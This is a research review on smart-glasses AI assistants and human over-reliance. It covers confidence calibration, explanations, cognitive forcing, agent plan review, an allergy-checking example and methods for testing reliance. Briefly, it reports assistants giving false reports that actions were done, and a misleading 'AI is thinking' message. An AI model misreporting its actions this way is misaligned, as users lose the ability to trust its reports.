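| 80% for every sign | 100 | 4 | €900 |
| 98% for 50 easy signs, 62% for 50 hard ones (both accurate) | 50 | 4.8 | €730 |
| 98% for the easy signs, 95% for the hard ones (overconfident) | 0 | 20 | €2,000 |

Separating easy signs from hard ones saves her €170. The overconfident assistant costs her far more than either of the others because she stops checking.

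Showing the AI's confidence, even accurately, helps only if the wearer can do something better than accept a doubtful answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which reviews this research, describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions did not improve, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### What inaccurate confidence does

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants first decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and gave a final answer. The scripted AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

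During ten practice photos in the second experiment, the researchers also told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each answer and on the AI's overall accuracy. Participants got no feedback on the 30 photos that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed that it was too high or low | Suggestions adopted | Adopted ones that were wrong | Rejected ones that were right | Gain in accuracy, in points |
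|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, no help | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80%, no help | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80%, with help | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 60%, no help | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60%, with help | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

The headings for the two kinds of error are an interpretation of what Li and colleagues call misuse and disuse. The figures can't mean that people accepted 28% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 73% of the right ones, because people would then have adopted between 27% and 28% of suggestions overall, not 57%.

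Without help, few people noticed that the AI's confidence was wrong, and its advice improved their accuracy much less than well-calibrated advice did. Most people noticed when they were given help. Those with the overconfident AI then accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They also trusted its predictions less (4.4 compared with 5.2), although the predictions were as good as before.

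Trust also fell among people who learned that an underconfident AI was better than it claimed. Neither acceptance nor under-reliance changed significantly in that group, although this information should encourage people to accept more of the AI's suggestions.

The wording of the warning may have made people too suspicious. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The warning also came with feedback, so the experiment can't show the effect of a warning alone.

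People respond to the confidence an AI states in each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI that was right on half of them and described its confidence as high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only two points where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

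The experiment's odds figures show that people who started with the right answer abandoned it about 32% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one with high confidence, and 12% when its confidence was low. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they still finished with a wrong one 35% of the time if its confidence was high and 86% if it was low. But the experiment compared a label that always showed high confidence when the AI was right and low confidence when it was wrong with a label that always did the reverse. A real assistant's confidence would fall between the two, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

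Confident mistakes can also lower people's trust in an AI's later answers and make them worse at judging those answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which people bet up to ten cents on whether they had judged a simulated AI's answer correctly. One group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row early on. Afterwards they bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that saw only calibrated answers, and they judged the AI correctly less often (78% compared with 89%). Their trust recovered slowly, although all 45 remaining answers had calibrated confidence. Players learned after every bet whether the AI had been right. People wearing smart glasses often don't find out, so their trust might stay high after the same five mistakes.

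### How well vision-language models rate their own answers

These experiments used scripted confidence figures, but a real assistant has to produce its own. The simplest method is to have the model include a confidence figure in its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier research that found vision-language models severely overconfident, including on damaged images. It compares the confidence that two small models state with the probabilities they compute internally. As the title suggests, the internal probabilities can indicate an error when the stated confidence does not. A company that runs its own model could use these probabilities, but developers who build on someone else's closed model often can't see them.

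Training can improve the stated figures. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to rate separately how well it perceived the picture and how sound its reasoning was. This would suit smart glasses, because "I can't read the sign clearly" suggests moving closer, whereas "I'm not sure how these rules combine" suggests asking someone. The method can also merge the two scores using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

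combined confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

Here v is confidence in the picture and r is confidence in the reasoning. If v is 30% and r is 90%, the combined figure is 45%, lower than the ordinary average of 60%.

But a model can do well on the usual calibration tests without judging the particular answer it gives. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained with this method. A larger version scored well on a standard measure, with stated confidence about eight percentage points away from actual accuracy on average. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's description of a picture with a quite different one, its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of comparisons, compared with about 40% for the same model without the extra training. When they hid all of the model's reasoning from it, its confidence went up.

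The untrained model's confidence also changed little after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", moving by no more than two percentage points 79% of the time. In one case it wrote six such phrases, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at nine out of ten.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how often it is right on easy and hard questions without inspecting each answer. For the driver, "80% sure" might then mean that the assistant gets about 80% of such signs right, even if it has just misread this one. The figure is still useful for deciding which kinds of question to check. The models were small, with four or eight billion adjustable values, and the detailed tests used mathematics problems with pictures, so the results may not apply to the larger models behind commercial glasses.

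### Reasons that persuade and reasons that help

Seeing an AI's reasons ought to help people spot its mistakes, because a wrong answer should come with a bad reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this online with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

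On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlights on the words behind the recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the other tasks either.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice helped people when the AI was right but made them do worse when it was wrong. Averaging the results hides this difference. The book reviews didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

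Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. For a parking sign, that might be "The middle panel suggests yes, but the arrow may point to the other side." People agreed less often with the doubtful recommendations. But doubting an answer doesn't help someone who can't work out the right one, and people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

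Similarly, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject wrong ones, according to a summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many earlier explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to understand and when the pay for right answers was higher.

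In the checking rule, a good explanation reduces the time a check takes. Suppose again that a check prevents an average loss of €4. Reading all three panels takes €5 worth of the driver's time, so it isn't worthwhile. If the assistant names the middle panel as the basis for its answer, she can check only that panel, which takes €2 worth of her time. That is worthwhile if reading one panel is as likely to reveal an error as reading all three. It may be less likely, because the assistant could have made its mistake by ignoring the bottom panel.

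The results of the two groups are compatible. Highlighted words in a short review save little effort, since the reader still has to consider the rest. For glasses, this favours reasons that point to something the wearer can inspect, such as "the middle panel starts at two", over reasons that only sound sensible, such as "parking is usually free in the morning".

### Showing what the assistant saw

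The camera view can reveal mistakes that the assistant's confidence and reasons don't. If the assistant correctly reads the text on the wrong sign, its confidence may be high and its reason may be sound, so the driver needs to know which sign it read, and when. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* warns that trust can erode quickly when users find it hard to inspect and correct what an assistant has inferred about their situation.

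CC-Glasses, a research system for the HoloLens 2, already shows users part of this information. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes how it helps people with colour vision deficiency by highlighting the area that a description such as "the red jar" refers to. Three people tried it on fourteen sets of questions, and it was less useful when the camera captured a different object from the one they had asked about. Three people are too few to show how reliably users can spot this mismatch from the highlight.

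A display can also show uncertainty about which object the wearer means. *Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues, 2026) presents 25 designs for marking objects in AR. Some mark several possible objects in different colours, so that a wearer who asks about "that sign" can then specify "the pink one". Others make the likelier objects more prominent, for example with a larger or less transparent mark. Two online experiments, with 60 and 40 people, compared how visible, distinguishable and easy to use the marks were. Participants didn't wear headsets, and the experiments didn't test whether the marks stopped people from accepting an answer about the wrong object.

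Showing the time of capture matters because wearers may not realise how much a delay affects them. In an experiment with an AR headset, Furuya and Gottsacker (2026) found that people's impressions of network errors did not match how the errors affected their performance. A note that the picture is five seconds old would at least warn a cyclist that the traffic light may have changed.

A camera image shows whether the sign was in view, but not whether the model read it correctly, and a sharp image might even make a misreading more convincing. An outline around the sign can also mislead if a separate program draws it after the model has answered, because it may surround the right sign even though the answer came from a web search.

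### XAIR, a guide to explanations in AR

To help designers decide which of this information to show and when, *XAIR* (Xu, Todi and colleagues, 2023) offers eight guidelines for explaining an AI's output in AR. The researchers, most of them from Meta, drew on more than 100 papers, a survey of 506 people and workshops with 12 experts.

In the survey, 90% of people wanted explanations of suggestions such as recipes or podcasts, but only 14% wanted them all the time. Most wanted explanations when they needed them, which interviews suggested was mainly when a suggestion was new or odd. About 31% thought it would be useful to know how certain the AI was, compared with 42% for details of the system's inputs and possible outputs.

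The guidelines follow these preferences:

- **When:** Keep an explanation available, but normally wait for the user to ask. Show it automatically only if the user has attention to spare and is surprised, is seeing something unfamiliar, or is dealing with an uncertain model.
- **What:** Choose the content to suit the user and the purpose. Start with a brief reason and offer more detail on request.
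- **How:** Use the same channel as the answer unless it is overloaded. A driver who sees a suggested detour should hear the reason. Prefer text to graphics, and attach explanations to real objects where possible, for example by circling the spots on a diseased leaf.

Ten designers tried the guidelines on two kitchen scenarios, and nine changed their designs and preferred the new versions. In one scenario, the glasses mistake steak for salmon and suggest salmon recipes. The system should ask the user whether the food is steak or salmon when its confidence is low, and at medium confidence it should suggest recipes but explain that the food looks like salmon. One designer chose to highlight the recognised ingredients at all times, because this would take almost no effort to understand.

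Xu and colleagues then built two of the designs for the HoloLens 2, and 12 people compared them with versions that gave no explanations. Participants strongly preferred the explanations, especially when the system mistook steak for salmon, and rated the system transparent and trustworthy. But the test measured opinions, not whether people rejected more wrong suggestions. It also used an error that people could see as soon as they looked at the shelf.

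The rule for automatic explanations may fail when the wearer most needs one. If an answer about a medicine dose is wrong but plausible, it won't surprise the wearer, and an overconfident model won't mark it as uncertain, so no explanation would appear. A cyclist in heavy traffic has no attention to spare for an explanation, so the system wouldn't show one, even if the answer was uncertain and a mistake could injure her. In that situation, it might be better to withhold the answer than to give it without the explanation.

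Meta has continued to work on the idea. Its patent application *System and method for providing explainable artificial intelligence within extended reality*, published in August 2026, covers explanations in headsets that also take account of the user's surroundings, state and profile, though the feature may not reach a product.

### What a headset may change

The few other tests in headsets give more evidence about what people like than about how they use advice. In *An Exploratory Study on AI-driven Visualisation Techniques on Decision Making*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2025) used a Meta Quest Pro to show eight postgraduate students a 360-degree video of a supermarket. Simulated AI help appeared in four forms: Inform gave facts, Nudge hinted at good options, Recommend ranked a few options, and Instruct picked one.

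All eight students preferred the Inform display when the shop had moved its aisles and the Recommend display when a product was out of stock. One wondered whether advertising fees influenced how the AI ranked information. A reason such as "best value" wouldn't answer that question, but naming the source of the ranking might. During a simulated fire drill, the Nudge display turned the whole view red, and one student felt too overwhelmed to make sense of the symbols. The students ranked the displays and gave interviews, so the study doesn't show which display led to better decisions.

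In *Exploring the Impact of User and System Factors on Human-AI Interactions*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how people doing spatial tasks in a headset are affected by the AI's performance and transparency, and by their own personality and general tendency to trust. According to Dong and colleagues, they recommend adapting the assistance to the individual. For AR in cars, Summerskill, Marshall and Filtness worked on a study in which 46 people sorted 11 visual features by how well each could show uncertainty. A feature that people readily understand in a sorting task may still be hard to notice while driving.

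Bansal's participants could reread a review and its highlighted words before deciding. But a small lens may have room for a confidence score such as "80%" or a brief reason, but not for both along with a legible camera view. A wearer crossing a road may ignore all three. An overlay can put a reason next to the object it refers to, but it may cover what the wearer needs to check.

Speech is the most restrictive format because the wearer can't skim it. At 150 words a minute, an assistant would need about 14 seconds to speak the confidence, reason and camera description from the parking example, and a pedestrian walks about 20 metres in that time. Audio glasses could give a short answer, mention doubt only when it is serious, and give the rest when the wearer asks "Why?" or "What did you see?" But she asks those questions only if she already suspects a mistake, so the answer itself may need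 to describe the sign, as in "Yes, according to the blue sign on your left."

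## Can an assistant's behaviour or the user's training reduce over-reliance?

An assistant can make the wearer think before she accepts an answer, or let her approve a plan before it acts. Training can show her in advance what the assistant's mistakes look like. Some of these measures reduced over-reliance in experiments, but others had no effect, and a few led people to reject good advice or make it worse. Nearly all of the evidence comes from studies on ordinary computers, often with a simulated AI.

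### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to reduce over-reliance in an online study of 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the most important ingredient. For example, it might miss the rice under a curry and suggest replacing the peppers.

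Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

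The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. The row for correct suggestions is an estimate based on the two rows above it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

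Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to the overall score. Scores rose by 19 points on the one meal in four that the AI got wrong, but fell by about five points on the other three, which almost cancelled out the gain. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. Forcing is therefore worth using mainly when following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a food allergy.

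The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether choosing first works better than waiting.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, people did best on the AI's mistakes with the systems they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into halves by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more and from 50% to 37% in the other half, but only the first drop was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. But when the AI was wrong, both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference may be smaller than they suggest. The people who enjoyed mental effort more were also the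 ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if its most important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

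People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered what might fail, but no group differed significantly from the one that clicked "Proceed". A second analysis reverses the ranking of the questions, but it also reverses which tasks were easy, so one of the analyses may contain a labelling mistake. Participants found the less effective question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forcing step by how much people like it.

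### Adapting to the user's trust

A forcing step wastes time if the user is already sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed the assistant's behaviour according to how much each person trusted it. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10, so the assistant didn't have to infer it.

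When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they went on to accept 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% if their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant added reasons why its answer was right if trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong if trust rose above 8. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance when trust was low by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance when trust was high by 10% to 23%. Giving the same kind of reasons with every answer helped less and sometimes made decisions worse. Some of the benefit of the supporting reasons may have come from the 15 seconds participants had to wait before they could answer.

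A delay can help even when the assistant gives no reasons for its answer. On the science questions, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer did not help. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra work.

The researchers repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. Adapting the assistant's behaviour to the user's trust lowered over-reliance at moments of high trust from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at moments of low trust from 65% to 44%.

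However, high trust is sometimes justified. If an assistant is much better than the user at a task, it could talk her out of good advice by arguing against its own answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing the user's trust with the assistant's ability instead of reacting to every high trust score.

### Could glasses estimate trust without asking?

Few people would rate their trust after every question about a bus timetable. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict the ratings from the history of each session. One of their five methods updates a score after each answer:

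new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest answer counts. If r is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.51, and one mistake then drops it to about 0.06.

This score had a correlation of 0.43 with the trust people reported, and the best of the five methods reached 0.51. None was good at detecting the moments of very high or low trust when the assistant should step in. Their F1 scores were at most 0.5, which is what a detector scores if it finds half of those moments and half of its alarms are false.

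These methods would be harder to use in glasses, because they relied on knowing whether each answer was right. A product would need other clues, such as how quickly the wearer acts, whether she looks at the label first and how often she ignores the advice. Collecting them could mean tracking her eyes and keeping the camera on after she has her answer, including when other people are in the room. The clues may also be weak. In Rejc's headset study, the time people spent looking at the correct manual was a poor predictor of whether they followed wrong instructions.

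A company could also use an estimate of trust to make people more compliant, for instance by offering a paid product when the wearer is least critical. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and say that users should know when an assistant is modelling their trust. For most wearers, it would be simpler to add more friction when a mistake could do more harm. The assistant would then need to recognise a question about medicine or allergies, but it wouldn't need to estimate the wearer's trust.

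### Reviewing an agent's plan

An AI agent that books flights or moves money can show its plan first, so the user can correct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit its plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or only watch. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly.

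| Task | Watched only | Edited the plan | Approved each action | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights (good plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
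| *Average* | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involvement helped when people could see and fix a particular fault. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one unless someone split the step. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who approved each action could catch this. The alarm plan needed no fixes, and editing it made the results significantly worse.

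Reviewing plans didn't improve people's judgment of them either. The researchers asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if people trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the answers were calibrated in every group. For the three flawed plans, the figure was never above 27%, so most people trusted plans they should have doubted. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. Taking part in planning or execution also increased participants' workload.

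An agent's plan shown on smart glasses should be short and include the details the wearer can best judge. Someone ordering coffee can easily check "one flat white, oat milk, €4.20, Station Road branch", but would learn little from six steps describing how the agent places the order.

### Practising with a faulty assistant

Telling people that a system can fail did not stop the students in the 1999 cockpit-style experiment from following wrong instructions. Letting people experience failures may work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Seeing the aid fail during training led people to check more of the information needed to verify its later diagnoses. It reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

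Results from medical training are less consistent. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after learning about common errors of judgment. But Sherbino found that teaching medical students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Both trials tested the participants' own reasoning, not their use of AI.

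It is unclear how long the benefit of seeing failures would last for someone wearing glasses. In the experiments by Rejc and by Dhuliawala and colleagues, trust stayed low for a while after the AI made mistakes, but each experiment lasted only one session. Lower trust also doesn't guarantee more checking. A person who sees three mistakes on the day she buys her glasses may check carefully that week, then stop after a month of good answers.

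Training can also go out of date if the company replaces the model behind the glasses, and practice would then need to cover the new model's weaknesses. In a useful exercise, the wearer might hold up a familiar packet, first in daylight and then in a dim kitchen, and compare the assistant's answers with the label. That would teach her when the assistant fails, whereas a general warning could also make her reject good advice, as happened when Li and colleagues warned people about an overconfident AI.

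### Changes for headsets

Several proposals would apply forcing, or something like it, to a headset assistant. The table shows how far the evidence supports each one.

| Proposed change | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask for the wearer's own choice first | On computers, forcing designs that included this step reduced over-reliance. Liu and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing for AR but did not test it. |
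| Switch from an embedded view to a map for decisions | In a headset, people chose better and over-relied less with a map than with an X-ray view. The experiment did not test switching between them. |
| Make advice look less realistic | Liu and colleagues propose this where over-reliance is a serious risk, but did not test it. |
| Ask for a second look at the object | Blind users who took more photos still found only half of a recognition system's errors. |
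| Decline to answer | On computers, this changed how often people accepted later advice, but all of that advice was right. |
| Report an action as done only after the system confirms it | In a headset, people often believed false reports. This shows the problem, not the effect of the remedy. |

For people who stay in the embedded view, Liu and colleagues suggest a warning when a place looks close through a wall but is a long walk away.

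*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI adviser that sometimes declines to give advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group was told that the adviser would give advice only when its input was useful, and it then showed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% switched to the recommended option if the adviser had sometimes declined, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

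This could help experts who ignore good advice. But it might increase over-reliance if the later advice is wrong, because a wearer may assume that an assistant that sometimes declines must be right whenever it answers. An assistant should therefore decline when it really can't tell, and explain what is missing. For example, "I can't see the bottom of the label" is more useful than "No advice available."

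Unlike the other changes, confirming actions requires no effort from the wearer. The software reports that a timer is running or a message has been sent only after checking. If it can't check, it can say, "I sent the reminder to your calendar, but I haven't received confirmation that it was added."

### A kitchen with a peanut allergy

Suppose a man wearing glasses with a small display is cooking a stir-fry for friends, and he has told the assistant that one of them has a severe peanut allergy. If it asked him to confirm every step, he would soon stop listening. The table shows where an extra step is worthwhile.

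| Step | What a mistake could cause | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a recipe | A dull dinner | Answers at once |
| Find the wok | A few wasted seconds | Answers at once |
| Check a jar of sauce | A severe allergic reaction | Asks him to read the label first |
| Replace a missing ingredient | A severe allergic reaction | Suggests one, then checks its label in the same way |
| Time the rice | Overcooked rice | Confirms once the timer is running |
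| Ask the guest about an ingredient | A reaction, if he assumes the answer is yes | Confirms once the message has gone, then waits for the reply |

The label check could work like this:

1. The assistant asks him to turn the jar until the whole ingredients list is in view. If glare hides part of it, the assistant asks for a second look.
2. It asks him whether he can see peanuts on the list, and he answers.
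3. It gives its own reading and names the jar: "I don't see peanuts in the black bean sauce either."
4. If either of them finds peanuts, or one of them can't read the whole list, he doesn't use the jar.

Asking him about every jar, including those in which the assistant has found peanuts, keeps his reading of the label independent. He could put those jars straight back without being asked. But if the assistant asked only about the others, he would soon learn that being asked means the jar is fine, and might read the label less carefully. Once they have both checked a jar, the assistant doesn't need to ask about it again that evening.

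The checking rule justifies treating the jar and the timer differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant wrongly clears one jar in 100, he would catch 90% of those mistakes by reading the jar himself, and a reaction does €10,000 of harm. Reading each jar then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × €10,000, or €90, and takes perhaps 20 seconds. If the timer fails equally often and each failure ruins €5 worth of rice, an equally reliable check saves less than five cents on average.

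If he and the assistant both read the ingredients, only one jar in 1,000 would get through wrongly. But if he skims the list because the assistant will check it too, and catches only half of its mistakes, that rises to one in 200. The assistant might also catch "groundnut", which he may not know means peanut. Both could misread small print, so their mistakes won't be fully independent.

The label can't show that someone used the same spoon for peanut butter. The assistant should therefore tell him what it found on the ingredients list, but never that the meal is safe. In a full headset, it could use an arrow to show him where the wok is, but a green tick on the jar would suggest more certainty than it can get from reading the label.

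### Will people put up with the extra steps?

People may click through the extra steps or turn them off. Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. That may be why the "Verify" prompts in the 1999 experiment didn't help.

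Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less likely to accept a system's recommendations when it made too many, a problem known as alert fatigue. They also cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments found it so demanding to weigh the AI's advice against their own judgment that they stopped using the AI in their decisions. A cook who gives up on the label check in this way might still read the label, or he might go back to asking the assistant and accepting its answer.

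An unnecessary step can do harm even when users take it seriously. In the experiment on agents, 104 of the 121 people who could edit the plans changed at least one, and they often made good plans worse.

Both problems are reasons to use friction sparingly. Buçinca and colleagues recommend saving the strongest steps for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help most, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that opposing reasons worked better when given only at moments of high trust than when given with every answer. The cook in the example would face the label check perhaps four times in an evening. He could also switch the check on himself when he invites the guest, and he may accept a step he has chosen more readily than one the manufacturer imposes on every meal.

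## How can a design team test whether users rely on the assistant appropriately?

A design team can test whether a label check or a confidence figure works by planting errors among the assistant's answers and counting how often users accept them. This testing is necessary because several measures of this kind had no effect in experiments. Researchers developed most of the methods for testing reliance for use in desktop experiments, but the methods also suit headsets.

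### Setting up the test

Suppose a team has built glasses that read food labels. The wearer holds up a packet and asks whether it contains any of five allergens, and the assistant answers yes or no. The test could go like this:

1. The team lists what the assistant could get wrong and ranks the errors by harm. A missed allergen comes far above a false alarm that wastes a packet. The list also covers false reports of actions, like the ambulance in the Dutch regulator's tests.
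2. The team runs the assistant on several hundred packets without any participants, to see what kinds of mistake it really makes. It then plants similar ones, in the assistant's usual voice.
3. The planted errors come in random order among correct answers. Each packet gets a right answer for some participants and a wrong one for others, so that the errors don't fall mainly on the hardest labels.
4. Participants read the label and give their own answer before they hear the assistant's.
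5. The team records whether they accept the assistant's answer, what they finally decide and how long they take.
6. At the end, the team tells participants which answers were wrong. The packets are empty, so nobody can eat from them.

In the second step, the team should use pictures captured and sent by the glasses. According to Meta's documentation for outside developers, the Bluetooth connection limits the video an app receives from Meta's glasses. When the connection is poor, the software lowers the resolution first and then the frame rate, and compression can spoil a picture even when the app reports high resolution. Meta also offers simulated glasses for testing apps, but a team that used only clean test pictures could miss errors caused by a poor connection.

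Choosing how many errors to plant is harder. If the real assistant is wrong once in 100 packets, two-thirds of participants who check 40 packets won't see an error, so researchers plant more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. A team could plant errors in 10% of answers for most participants and in 3% for another group, then check whether the second group accepts a larger share of the errors it sees.

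Results may also depend on who takes part in the test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used laypeople or crowd workers. People who live with a food allergy may read labels much more carefully than people who are paid to take part in a test. If blind people will use the glasses, the team needs to include blind participants and let them check answers as they normally would.

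### Telling following from agreeing

The two basic measures are

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected for something worse / right suggestions shown

A team should report how often users accept correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a combined score can hide a problem with one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

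The over-reliance rate also mixes two different events. Someone who accepts a wrong "no" may have read the label correctly and let the assistant change her mind, or she may have missed the allergen herself. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two by asking for a first answer, and they count only the cases in which that answer and the advice differ:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

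relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases in which the user's first answer matches the assistant's advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can infer reliance from those cases.

In an invented example, 50 people each check 40 packets, and the assistant is wrong about four of the 40. The assistant gives 2,000 answers in total, of which 200 are wrong.

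| First answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 360 | 270 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

People accepted 100 of the 200 wrong answers, so the over-reliance rate is 50%. They rejected 90 of the 1,800 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 5%. Relative AI reliance is 270/360, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 100/160, or 62.5%.

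In 60 cases, people had the right answer and switched to the assistant's wrong one. In the other 40, they had already made the same mistake as the assistant, and would probably have made it without the glasses.

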